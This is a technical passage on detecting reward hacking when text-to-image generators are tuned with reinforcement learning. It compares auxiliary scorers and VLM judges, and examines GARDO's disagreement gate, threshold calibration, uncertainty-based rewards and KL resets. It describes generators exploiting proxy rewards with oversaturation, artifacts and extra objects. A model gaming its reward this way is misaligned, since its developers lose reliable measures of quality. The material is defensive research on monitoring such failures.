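| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters | 1.5 million pairs | The same mixture as HPSv2 |

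PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same version of CLIP, and Aesthetic also relies on CLIP embeddings. ImageReward uses BLIP, a separate vision-language network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, chose BLIP because it predicted people's choices more accurately than CLIP on the same data (65.1 percent against 63.0). Trained annotators rated each picture and then ranked between four and nine pictures per prompt. The paper lists distorted and duplicated body parts among the problems to fix, which may make ImageReward more sensitive to them.

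Each of the four scorers gives a picture a single score, with no breakdown of the reasons for it. That score combines the match with the prompt, the anatomy and the lighting, so pleasant lighting can make up for an extra finger.

Attractive faces can have the same effect. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes one at a time in 100 photographs of faces, producing 16,000 pictures. The correlation between the score and the strength of the "attractive" edit was 0.68 for HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward. For every scorer except ImageReward, no other attribute had a stronger correlation. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, was prompted for an attractive face and the much newer GPT-Image-2 for an unattractive one. The older model's face scored higher on ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 despite visible artefacts.

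The raters' instructions may explain part of the difference between the scorers. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces, some by image fidelity and others by aesthetic preference. Both groups gave higher ranks to faces they found attractive, but the effect was stronger in the aesthetic group. ImageReward's raters judged fidelity, which is consistent with its weaker correlation, but its different backbone could also be the cause.

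*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports other biases that appear when developers optimise pictures against these scorers. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percent for female subjects and 7 percent for male ones. With HPS and ImageReward, pictures of people from varied backgrounds converged on White subjects. If a proxy pushes the generator in the same direction, these scorers will give the resulting pictures high win rates and $U$ will stay low.

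Yuan and colleagues studied brightness, composition and colour in inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt they made 16 candidates, used one scorer to pick the best and the worst, and trained the generator to favour the best. GPT-4 then rated the results. With BrushNet as the generator, training on HPSv2's choices gave a colour rating of 81.3, and training on PickScore's gave 70.6. Brightness and complexity of composition were also rated higher with HPSv2. With FLUX.1 Fill, a newer model, the colour ratings were 71.0 and 69.8, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the generator.

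The training data suggest a cause. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the winning pictures 4.1 points higher on colour and 3.6 points higher on composition than the losing ones. In 1,000 pairs from PickScore's data, the gaps were −0.2 and 0.2. Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 scores bright, detailed, vivid pictures higher, while PickScore scores dim, simple, muted ones higher. The evidence for the HPSv2 claim is good. But the winners and losers in PickScore's data had nearly the same colour ratings, so PickScore may only seem to favour muted pictures when compared with HPSv2.

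If the proxy rewards strong colours, HPSv2 would be a poor check on it, because HPSv2 would also give oversaturated pictures a high win rate. PickScore should be better, but it isn't reliable either. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, training on HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated and still raised PickScore.

HPSv3 has the largest training set and the newest backbone of the four, but generators can exploit it too. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still scored high.

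### Image-quality models and vision-language judges

MANIQA and DeQA estimate the technical quality of a picture without an undamaged original to compare it with. MANIQA is a neural network built for this task, while DeQA uses a language model that accepts pictures and computes the score from the probabilities of particular answer words. Models of this kind usually learn from people's ratings of pictures with blur, noise or compression damage. They do not check the picture against the prompt, and a sharp, clean picture of a hand with seven fingers can still score highly.

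A vision-language judge is more flexible because the developer can ask it about anything, including the prompt. Some judges are general models given suitable instructions, while others, such as UnifiedReward, have been further trained to score images.

The main practical problem with these judges is ties. Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, score single pictures from MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. It gave the preferred picture the higher score in 26.5 percent of pairs. Counting each tie as half correct raises this to 58.0 percent, which means that 63 percent of the pairs were tied. The much stronger Gemini 3 Flash tied on 51 percent. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given both pictures at once and had to choose, its accuracy was 59.4 percent, hardly better than 58.0, so its main weakness as a single-picture scorer was using too few distinct scores.

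Ties in an auxiliary scorer raise $U$. If 63 percent of the pairs in a group of 24 are tied, the scorer's average win rate falls from 0.48 to about 0.18. If it is the only auxiliary scorer, the average $U$ rises by 0.30 even though the pictures are the same. Counting each tie as half a win removes this shift but can't recover the order of the tied pictures. It is better to ask the scorer a yes-or-no question and use the probability of the answer as the score, since two pictures rarely get exactly the same probability.

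### Clean and broken pictures

Hong and colleagues tested several scorers directly on the distorted and duplicated objects that appeared with every reward they trained on. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each generated from the same prompt, and used human judgement to decide which picture was clean and which had visible artifacts. For each pair, a scorer gets 1 if it scores the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

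| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Broken picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

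Random guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 19 times in 20, so HPSv2 and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. Aesthetic and MANIQA do slightly worse than guessing, scoring the broken picture higher in more than half the pairs. The cause isn't clear, but the broken pictures may also have been more colourful or more detailed.

GARDO's two auxiliary scorers thus have accuracies of 0.42 and 0.68 on this kind of flaw, so one prefers the broken picture more often than not, while the other, ImageReward, usually prefers the clean one. In a group of two pictures, one clean and one broken, the average of the two win rates favours the clean picture when both scorers do and is tied when they disagree. If a tie counts as half correct, the accuracy of the average is the mean of the two accuracies, about 0.55, which is lower than ImageReward's accuracy alone.

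Ties explain UnifiedReward's result. It gave both pictures the same score on 92 pairs, but when its scores differed, it favoured the clean picture 78 percent of the time, against 68 percent for ImageReward. A version with finer scores might well outperform ImageReward.

The test has clear limits. It is small, it covers one kind of flaw, and it leaves out PickScore and HPSv3. It also cannot show how a scorer responds to blurred backgrounds, noise or oversaturation, and there Aesthetic has a better record. When He and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward with another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, and no KL penalty, the averages changed as follows:

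| Scorer | Untuned model | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the proxy) | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 4.23 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.85 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 5.66 |
| CLIP text match | 28.2 | 28.8 |

The Aesthetic and ImageReward scores both fell, as they did in the text-recognition run. The CLIP score rose, so it would have been useless as an auxiliary scorer here. These averages over whole sets of pictures show that a scorer can fail on warped rackets and still respond to a general loss of quality. They don't prove that a scorer would pick out the worst of 24 pictures from the same model.

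Aesthetic and ImageReward sometimes disagree about that loss. After 1,200 steps with a KL penalty, Aesthetic fell to 4.55 while ImageReward rose to 0.89. Either score alone would have been misleading about that run, whichever was right.

### Agreement with people on ordinary pictures

Developers usually choose a scorer by its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture that people preferred. Li and colleagues measured this on four benchmarks. The table lists their averages with Kao and colleagues' results on MMRB2 and Hong and colleagues' accuracies on broken pictures, all in percent.

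| Scorer | Average of four benchmarks | MMRB2 | Clean against broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3 | 53.0 | 68 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 57.4 | not tested |
| HPSv2 | 70.1 | 54.6 | 53 |
| UnifiedReward | 72.8 | 59.8 | 65 |
| HPSv3 | 74.8 | 59.4 | not tested |

ImageReward has the lowest ordinary preference accuracy of the five, and HPSv3 has the highest. But although ImageReward trails HPSv2 by 5 points on ordinary pictures, it beats it by about 15 on broken ones. Aesthetic does worse than chance on broken pictures, even though Xu and colleagues measured its preference accuracy at 57.4 percent, which is better than chance.

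The two tests measure different things. Most ordinary pairs differ in composition, style or how well they follow the prompt, and a scorer can judge many of them correctly even if it doesn't respond to a warped racket. Hacked pictures may also be rare among these pairs.

The preference figures also need some care, because two of the four benchmarks come from the same data collections as HPSv2 and HPSv3, and HPSv3 does best on both. On GenAI-Bench, which comes from neither collection, UnifiedReward leads with 72.4 percent to HPSv3's 71.0. All five scorers do much worse on MMRB2, where none has an advantage from its training data, and ImageReward is close to guessing. Kao and colleagues used a version of UnifiedReward with a different backbone from the one Li and colleagues tested. A score of 100 percent is not a realistic target, though, because two of the annotators in the ImageReward project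 agreed with each other only 65.3 percent of the time.

### Building a scorer for one flaw

Hong and colleagues responded to these results by building ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model one carefully worded question. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and revised only the question, which was originally "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"

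An automatic procedure then improves the wording with the help of about 200 generated pictures, each with a label for whether it contains artifacts:

1. The vision-language model answers the current question for the labelled pictures, and the procedure collects those it gets wrong.
2. A language model looks at a sample of the mistakes, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
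3. The procedure scores every version by how much probability it leads the vision-language model to put on the correct answers.
4. The best few versions go into the next round.

The question that came out of this names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. To score a picture, ArtifactReward takes the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and normalises them:

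$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "yes", 0.6 to "no" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.75. The score varies continuously, so ties are rare.

ArtifactReward reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs, with 161 right, 39 wrong and 2 ties. Hong and colleagues don't make clear whether any of the test pictures were also among the 200 or so used for tuning. If they were, 0.80 overstates the accuracy, though probably only modestly, because a question of a few dozen words can't memorise 200 pictures the way a network's weights can. A bigger concern is that the question's wording fits the artifacts in this collection, and a new generator may produce others. ArtifactReward also never receives the prompt, so a flawless picture of the wrong object gets a high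 score.

Hong and colleagues designed it as an extra reward to maximise during training, but it can work equally well as an auxiliary scorer. In principle, the recipe also works for other flaws. For example, a developer who expects blurred backgrounds could label a couple of hundred pictures for blur and tune a question about it.

Kao and colleagues' AutoRubric-T2I is an alternative for developers who can't name the flaw in advance. It starts from 256 pairs of pictures in which people preferred one. A vision-language model explains each choice and turns the explanations into general criteria. A judge model then estimates the probability of "yes" for each picture on each criterion, and a regression selects and weights the criteria that best predict people's choices. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the weighted sum reached 62.5 percent accuracy on MMRB2, compared with 59.4 percent for HPSv3.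 This accuracy is on ordinary preferences, so it isn't evidence that the method catches hacked pictures. But the separate criterion scores let a developer see why a picture ranked low, which HPSv3's single score doesn't show.

### Matching the scorers to the proxy

The most useful criterion is how sensitive a scorer is to the flaws the proxy is likely to produce. A text-recognition proxy is likely to produce noise and blurred backgrounds, and Aesthetic and ImageReward are a reasonable choice for it because both scores fell when those flaws appeared. An object-detector proxy is likely to produce bare scenes and warped objects as well. For warped objects, ImageReward is better paired with an artifact question than with Aesthetic.

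Before the main run, a developer can test how often each scorer prefers a clean picture to a hacked one. A short training run without a KL penalty will usually produce some hacked pictures, which people can pair with clean pictures for the same prompts. Scoring 200 pairs takes little computation and estimates each scorer's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. A scorer near 50 percent mostly adds noise to the average, and one clearly below 50 percent should be left out.

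The auxiliary scorers should also differ from the proxy in backbone, training data and instructions to raters. The scorers in the FLUX.1-dev experiment by He and colleagues may not differ enough, because the proxy, HPSv2, and one of the two auxiliary scorers, Aesthetic, are both built on CLIP. PickScore would be even closer to HPSv2, since both start from exactly the same network. ImageReward differs from HPSv2 in all three respects, and asking a vision-language model about oversaturation would differ even more. These differences make shared errors less likely but do not rule them out.

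The developer can easily count ties on the same 200 pairs. If a judge ties often, the developer should switch from its written score to the probability of its answer before rejecting the judge.

Compute is the last consideration because it matters only among scorers that work. Each auxiliary scorer has to score every training picture, and Aesthetic and ImageReward are much smaller than HPSv3 or a judge with 7 billion parameters. It also helps to keep one good scorer out of the calculation of $U$, as a held-out scorer for evaluating the tuned generator.

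## Setting the threshold and calibrating the flag

A disagreement score ranks the images in a group from most to least suspect, but the developer still has to decide which ones to flag. He et al. flag a fixed share of each group instead of setting a fixed cut-off for $U$, and apply the KL penalty only to the flagged images.

### The percentile gate

The share is called $k$ and starts at 0.1. For each prompt, the threshold is the value of $U$ that separates the top $k$ of the group from the rest, and the method flags image $i$ if

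$$U_i > \text{Percentile}\big(\{U_1,\dots,U_G\},\ 1-k\big)$$

Ten percent of 24 images is 2.4, so the number of flags depends on how the software computes a percentile. The usual method interpolates between neighbouring values and gives three flags. If the third and fourth highest scores are equal, the threshold equals them too, and the strict inequality excludes both images, leaving two flags. Such ties are fairly common because, with two auxiliary scorers and 24 images, $U$ can only vary in steps of 1/48.

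The gate needs no labelled images, and it adds a predictable amount of penalty to every training step. However, it flags two or three images even in a group where nothing is wrong. If all 24 images have the same proxy score, their advantages are all zero, so a developer can skip the group.

### How the share changes during training

After each step, GARDO compares the mean of $U$ in the current batch with its values over the last 20 epochs. If the new mean is above the highest of them, $k$ is multiplied by 1.1, up to a limit of 1. If it is below the lowest, $k$ is multiplied by 0.9. Otherwise $k$ stays the same. (The written description has the window store the maximum and minimum of $U$, while the pseudocode stores batch means. The pseudocode must be the intended version, since a mean can hardly ever exceed the largest individual scores of the last 20 epochs.)

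Under the published formula, the rule flags fewer images as ties increase, because the batch mean of $U$ depends only on ties, as shown earlier. The intention is presumably to penalise more images when the proxy becomes less trustworthy. Suppose a text-recognition run begins with 60 tied pairs per group and reaches 200 as the spelling improves. The mean falls from −0.10 to −0.35, repeatedly setting new lows, and each new low cuts $k$ by a tenth. With the usual percentile, two cuts reduce the flags from three to two per group, and eight cuts reduce them to one. The proxy is therefore checked less when it is close to its maximum, roughly the opposite of what one would want late in training.

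The harm is smaller for groups that are completely tied, because they give the generator nothing to learn from. But $k$ applies to every prompt, including those where the proxy still gives the images different scores.

$k$ can also change for other irrelevant reasons. For example, a batch of harder prompts produces fewer ties and can raise $k$. If the number of ties only fluctuated at random, about one step in 21 would set a new high and one in 21 a new low. Each such pair would multiply $k$ by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so $k$ would typically lose about a quarter of its value over 600 steps. With a learned proxy such as HPSv2, which almost never gives two images the same score, the mean is zero at every step and $k$ should stay at 0.1, unless rounding errors in the last decimal places trigger the rule. Counting a tie as half a win is an otherwise sensible correction, but it has the same effect for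 any proxy and so switches the adaptation off.

These conclusions come from the formula, and the software may behave differently. He and colleagues report that only about 10 percent of the images received the penalty, which suggests that $k$ did not collapse in that run. Perhaps the rises and falls cancelled out, or the program handles ties differently. Anyone using the adaptation should check how the published code handles ties, then log $k$ and the number of ties during the run.

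### What a fixed share implies

Even with $k$ constant, a quota matches the number of hacked images only by chance. Suppose we flag 100 of 1,000 images. If 20 are hacked, at most 20 of the flags can be correct. If 600 are hacked, we can catch at most 100 of them, or about 17 percent. These limits hold however good the scorers are.

Real detectors fall short of the limits. Detectors are often measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The last two columns of the table assume an AUROC of 0.8 and normally distributed scores with the same spread for hacked and clean images.

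| Images that are hacked | Flags that are right, at best | Hacked images caught, at best | Flags that are right, AUROC 0.8 | Hacked images caught, AUROC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 100% | 9% | 45% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| 60% | 100% | 17% | 94% | 16% |

Early in a run, most flags would be false alarms, and late in a bad run, most hacked images would go unflagged. False alarms do little harm if a flag only triggers a mild penalty, but they are a bigger problem if the developer discards flagged images or pays people to review them.

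GARDO applies its quota to each prompt separately, which makes its errors worse when hacking is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose a training step uses six prompts with 24 images each, and the generator has learned to exploit the proxy on only one prompt, where all 24 images are hacked. The gate flags three images per prompt, or 18 in total. Only the three flags on the hacked prompt are correct, and the other 21 hacked images go unflagged.

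Failure rates vary widely between kinds of prompt. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kim, Jeong and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked three people whether each image matched its prompt. By majority vote, 91 percent of the images matched for prompts about colours, 14 percent for prompts about spatial arrangement and 0.4 percent for prompts that asked for lettering. A uniform failure rate of 10 percent would have been about right for colours but far too low for the other two. These figures measure mismatches rather than reward hacking, and current generators make far fewer such mistakes.

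He and colleagues found that penalising about 10 percent of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments, but this doesn't mean that about 10 percent of the images were hacked.

### From a rank difference to a probability

$U$ is a difference between two ranks, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that an image has an 80 percent chance of being hacked. This is a drawback of flagging every image with $U$ above a fixed value, such as 0.5, even though the number of flags could then rise and fall with the amount of hacking.

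To get a probability, we also need to know how common hacking is. Suppose 40 percent of hacked images have $U$ above 0.5, compared with 8 percent of clean ones, which is about what random rankings produce. If 2 percent of all images are hacked, the probability that a flagged image is hacked is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.40}{0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.08} \approx 0.09$$

If 60 percent are hacked, the same calculation gives 0.88.

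And the 40 percent would not stay constant, because hacked images compete with each other. Take an ideal case in which $h$ of the $B$ images in a group are hacked, each of them beats every clean image on the proxy, and each loses to every clean image on the auxiliary scorers. Among themselves, the hacked images win half their comparisons on average (ignoring ties). Their mean disagreement score is then

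$$\bar{U}_{\text{hacked}} = \frac{(B-h) + \frac{h-1}{2}}{B} - \frac{\frac{h-1}{2}}{B} = 1 - \frac{h}{B}$$

which is just the share of clean images in the group. A single hacked image among 24 gets 0.96. With 12 hacked images the average is 0.50, and with 20 it is 0.17, even though the scorers separate hacked from clean perfectly in all three cases. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would catch the lone offender and miss most of the 20.

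Labelled images can turn $U$ into a probability, within limits. People look at a sample of training images and mark each as hacked or clean, and the developer fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{hacked} \mid U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bU)}}$$

The labels determine $a$ and $b$. The developer can then flag images whose probability is above a threshold, and set that threshold based on how much harm a false alarm would do.

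If 2 percent of images are hacked, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 hacked images. It is more efficient to label, say, 100 images from each of several ranges of $U$ and then weight each range by its share of all images. The labels should also come from several stages of the run, because the same $U$ means different things at different stages, and a curve fitted at step 100 may be badly off by step 500. Adding the raw auxiliary scores to the regression should help, because they can fall when the whole group gets worse, whereas $U$ cannot.

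Labellers also need a question they can answer about each image. The formal definition of reward hacking compares a generator's average quality with that of the model before tuning, so it cannot be applied to a single image. The closest equivalent is probably to show labellers the tuned and untuned models' images for the same prompt and ask whether the tuned model's image is worse.

### Comparing with the untuned model

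An automatic judge can make the same comparison during training. Ban and colleagues use two detectors, one for each failure they had found in FLUX.2-dev. Garbled lettering is visible in a single image, so the first detector is a fixed question about that image alone. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge this way, because it isn't obvious how realistic a picture in a given illustrator's style should look. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, therefore compares the new image with one the frozen base model made for the same prompt, and either picks the more photorealistic one or rates them the same. It makes each comparison twice, with the images in reverse order the second time, because such judges tend to favour one position.

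A detector like this uses a standard from outside the group, so it can flag any number of the 24 images, from none to all, depending on how many have drifted towards photorealism.

The comparison is meaningful only where the drift is a fault, so a language model checks each training prompt in advance for whether photorealism would conflict with it. Without this applicability check, the detector also flags photographs that the user asked for. Ban and colleagues measured the effect by training with and without the check and using Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the results with the base model's images. With their own preference reward, the tuned model won 63 percent of comparisons with the check and 56 percent without it. With PickScore, both versions won 57 percent, though the version with the check was ahead by 3 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

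The same idea works for numerical scorers. The untuned model's stored images for each prompt, suggested earlier as a baseline for standardised scores, can also be used to calculate win rates. A new image's win rate on a scorer is the share of those stored images that it beats. If every image in a group beats 22 of 24 stored images on the proxy and 4 of 24 on each auxiliary scorer, the difference in win rates is 0.75 for the entire group, whereas the ordinary $U$ would still average about zero.

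Developers can also set the threshold without labels by generating a second set of images with the untuned model, comparing them with the stored ones, and choosing the value that only 1 percent of the new images exceed. The false-alarm rate is then about 1 percent for images like the untuned model's.

Real improvement would also raise the difference. If the generator learns to spell and nothing else changes, its images might beat 90 percent of the stored images on text recognition and 50 percent on the auxiliary scorers, a difference of 0.4 with no loss of quality. The developer should therefore add a second condition for flagging an image, such as beating fewer than a fifth of the stored images on the auxiliary scorers. The ordinary $U$ largely avoids this problem because the other images in the group have improved too.

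The stored images have to come from the original model. GARDO replaces its reference model with the current generator at least every 100 steps, and a detector that used this moving reference would gradually stop flagging hacked images. Comparing images with the original model's also can't reveal faults that the original model already had, such as often drawing six fingers.

### The proxy's own confidence

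Another approach estimates the uncertainty of the proxy's scores and treats uncertain scores as unreliable. It needs no second scorer or reference images.

An early version for image generators is TextNorm, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores the image against the real prompt $x_0$ and against $m$ similar prompts with different meanings. For "two dogs" these might be "three dogs" and "three cats". With $y$ for the image and $r$ for the reward model, the normalised reward is

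$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between the scores count. Suppose the image scores 1.2 for the real prompt and $\tau$ is 0.25. If the two alternatives score 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 0.94. If they score 1.1 and 0.3, it is only 0.59, because the scorer can barely tell whether it is looking at two dogs or three. The result doesn't depend on the other images in the group. It does depend on $\tau$ and on how many alternatives there are, so it isn't a calibrated probability either.

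Whether normalising PickScore helps depends on the alternative prompts used. On the labelled images, PickScore alone had an average AUROC of 0.764 for separating matching images from mismatched ones. Normalising over random prompts lowered this to 0.641, while using alternatives written by a language model raised it to 0.780.

Kim and colleagues also combined ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts they subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

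$$r_\lambda = \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\big(r_n - \bar{r}\big)^2$$

Here $r_n$ is the normalised reward from model $n$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean over the $K$ models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the two models give 0.9 and 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the result is 0.66, slightly below the mean of 0.70. The combination raised the AUROC to 0.822, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the temperature and the penalty were tuned on the same benchmark. Unlike $U$, this penalty is the same whichever model gives the higher reward, and both models contribute to the reward that the generator maximises.

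TextNorm's confidence reflects how well an image matches its prompt, but not the image's quality. When reinforcement learning used TextNorm, people found that the images matched their prompts much better than with ImageReward or PickScore alone, but were of lower quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because their annotators had judged mainly the match with the prompt. If the prompt asked for two dogs, a blurred picture of exactly two dogs would get a high confidence.

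### Predicted variance

A newer method, SURE, trains the reward model to predict its own uncertainty. Li and colleagues apply it to partly denoised images in the compressed form that the generator works with. For each image the model outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $v$. The variance is the sum of a fixed amount for the noise level and a residual that the model predicts from the image, the prompt and the denoising step. The probability that people prefer image A to image B is

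$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 1 and a total variance of 1, the probability is 84 percent. With a total variance of 4, it is 69 percent.

The model learns the variance from ordinary comparisons, so annotators don't have to label how certain they were. When the model ranks a pair correctly, training reduces the predicted variance, which makes the prediction more confident. When it ranks a pair wrongly, a larger variance reduces the loss, so training increases the variance. The model could end up predicting high variance for every pair, so Li and colleagues add a penalty on the logarithm of the variance to prevent this. Without the penalty, average preference accuracy fell from 73.5 to 68.7 percent.

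One comparison provides information only about the sum of the two variances, so it can't show which image was harder to judge. Separating the variances requires looking at patterns across many pairs.

On 2,000 pairs, the residual variance was 24 percent higher on average when the model ranked the pair wrongly, and its AUROC for detecting wrong rankings was 0.69. Accuracy was 79.4 percent on all the pairs and 90.1 percent on the half with the lowest variance. Flagging the other half would catch roughly three quarters of the errors, but about 69 percent of the flagged rankings would be correct. As Li and colleagues point out, the pairs were also in the model's training data. Images from a generator that is exploiting the reward will resemble that data less.

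The variance was also much higher for pairs that people were unsure about, at 0.237 for the least confident group and 0.067 for the most confident. It therefore probably largely reflects how close two images are in quality. It may miss hacked images, because the model can be confident and wrong about them.

SURE doesn't flag images. It gives each one a weight according to its reliability, $\rho = 1/\sqrt{v}$, compared with the average reliability $\bar{\rho}$ of the images at the same denoising step:

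$$\text{weight} = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_p \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\rho}{\bar{\rho}} - 1,\ 0\right),\ B_p\right)$$

The constant $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is the minimum weight, $\lambda_p$ sets how much reliability counts, and $B_p$ caps the bonus. For example, three images with variances of 0.25, 1 and 1 have reliabilities of 2, 1 and 1. The average is 1.33, so the first image is 50 percent above average. If $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is 0.5 and the other two constants are 1, the weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying all three variances by 100 would leave these weights unchanged. The model predicts a variance for each image separately, but the weighting rule uses it only to compare images with each other. Like GARDO's percentile, the rule therefore can't detect when a whole batch becomes unreliable.

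Li and colleagues compared training with SURE to training with DiNa-LRM, an earlier reward model whose uncertainty depends only on the noise level. With DiNa-LRM, the reward kept rising after the HPSv3 score, used as an independent check, had begun to fall. With SURE, the two rose together for longer and reached better values. SURE's reward model is also more accurate, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the weighting. A developer who already has a model of this kind could keep the predicted variance on its original scale and compare it with the variance predicted for the untuned generator's images. This would at least show when the proxy's predictions have become less certain across a whole batch.

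## Deciding what to do with a flagged image

A flag affects training only if the training procedure acts on it. The developer can restrain the generator on the flagged image, cancel the image's reward, or add the auxiliary scores to the reward so that the image's reward is lower from the start. The table applies each response to the five signs from the earlier example. Only image 1, which has perfect lettering but ranks last on both auxiliary scorers, is flagged.

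| Image | $U$ | Ordinary advantage | KL penalty on flagged images | Reward cancelled | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.06, plus the penalty | 0.21 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.77 | −1.77 | −1.56 | −1.74 |

Image 1 has the highest advantage in ordinary training. Only the mixed reward turns it negative, which makes the image less likely.

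### Restraining the generator

GARDO leaves the flagged image's reward alone and adds a KL penalty for that image. For the $G$ images of one prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{RL}} + \mathbb{1}(U_i > \epsilon_U)\,\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary GRPO loss for image $i$, $\epsilon_U$ is the percentile threshold, and $\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty with its coefficient $\beta$.

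The penalty pulls the tuned network back towards the reference model's predictions for the partly denoised pictures that led to the flagged image. It doesn't measure the flaw itself, so it does nothing to sharpen a blurred background if the reference model, starting from the same pictures, would also have blurred it.

Image 1's advantage of 1.06 therefore makes it more likely, while the penalty resists any departure from the reference model. He and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 0.04 for flagged images, compared with 0.01 in their GRPO runs that penalise every image. With three flags in a group of 24, the average coefficient is 0.04 × 3/24 = 0.005, half that of the GRPO runs. They don't report a run that applies a coefficient of 0.005 to every image, so some of GARDO's speed may come from penalising less overall.

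The case for restraining only some images rests on the distribution that a generator would reach with a penalty on every image:

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$$

The exponential favours the worse of two images only when the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. He et al. conclude that only images with misleading rewards need the penalty. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't prove it, because penalising only some images changes the distribution that training converges to, and they don't derive the new one.

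GARDO also scales the advantages to keep the pictures varied. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, measured with DINOv3, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. An image at distance 0.3 keeps three times as much of its advantage as one at 0.1. This can work against the gate, because a single hacked picture among 23 ordinary ones may look unlike the rest and so keep a larger share of its advantage.

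### Resetting the reference model

He and colleagues found that training still slowed down with the gate in place, because the generator kept moving away from a fixed reference model. GARDO therefore replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps without a reset. Just after a reset the two networks are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero, and the penalty has no effect on flagged images until the generator moves away from the new reference.

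The formula above also provides the argument for resetting. If two images have equal proxy rewards, the tuned generator produces them in the reference model's proportions, so a good image that the untuned model almost never produces will stay rare. This can greatly reduce accuracy. On a counting task, accuracy after 2,000 steps was 0.41 with a penalty of 0.04 on every image and 0.77 without a penalty.

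But resets weaken the protection too. Suppose that the penalty applied to every image and that training converged before each reset. The first interval would multiply each image's probability by $\exp(\tilde{R}/\beta)$, up to a constant. The second would start from the result and multiply by the same factor again. After $n$ intervals,

$$p_n(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{n\,\tilde{R}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

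where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This is the same as one long run with $\beta$ divided by $n$. Six intervals at 0.04 would be equivalent to a single run at about 0.007. Real intervals end well before convergence, so the effect is smaller, but nothing in the method limits how far the generator can eventually drift from the original model.

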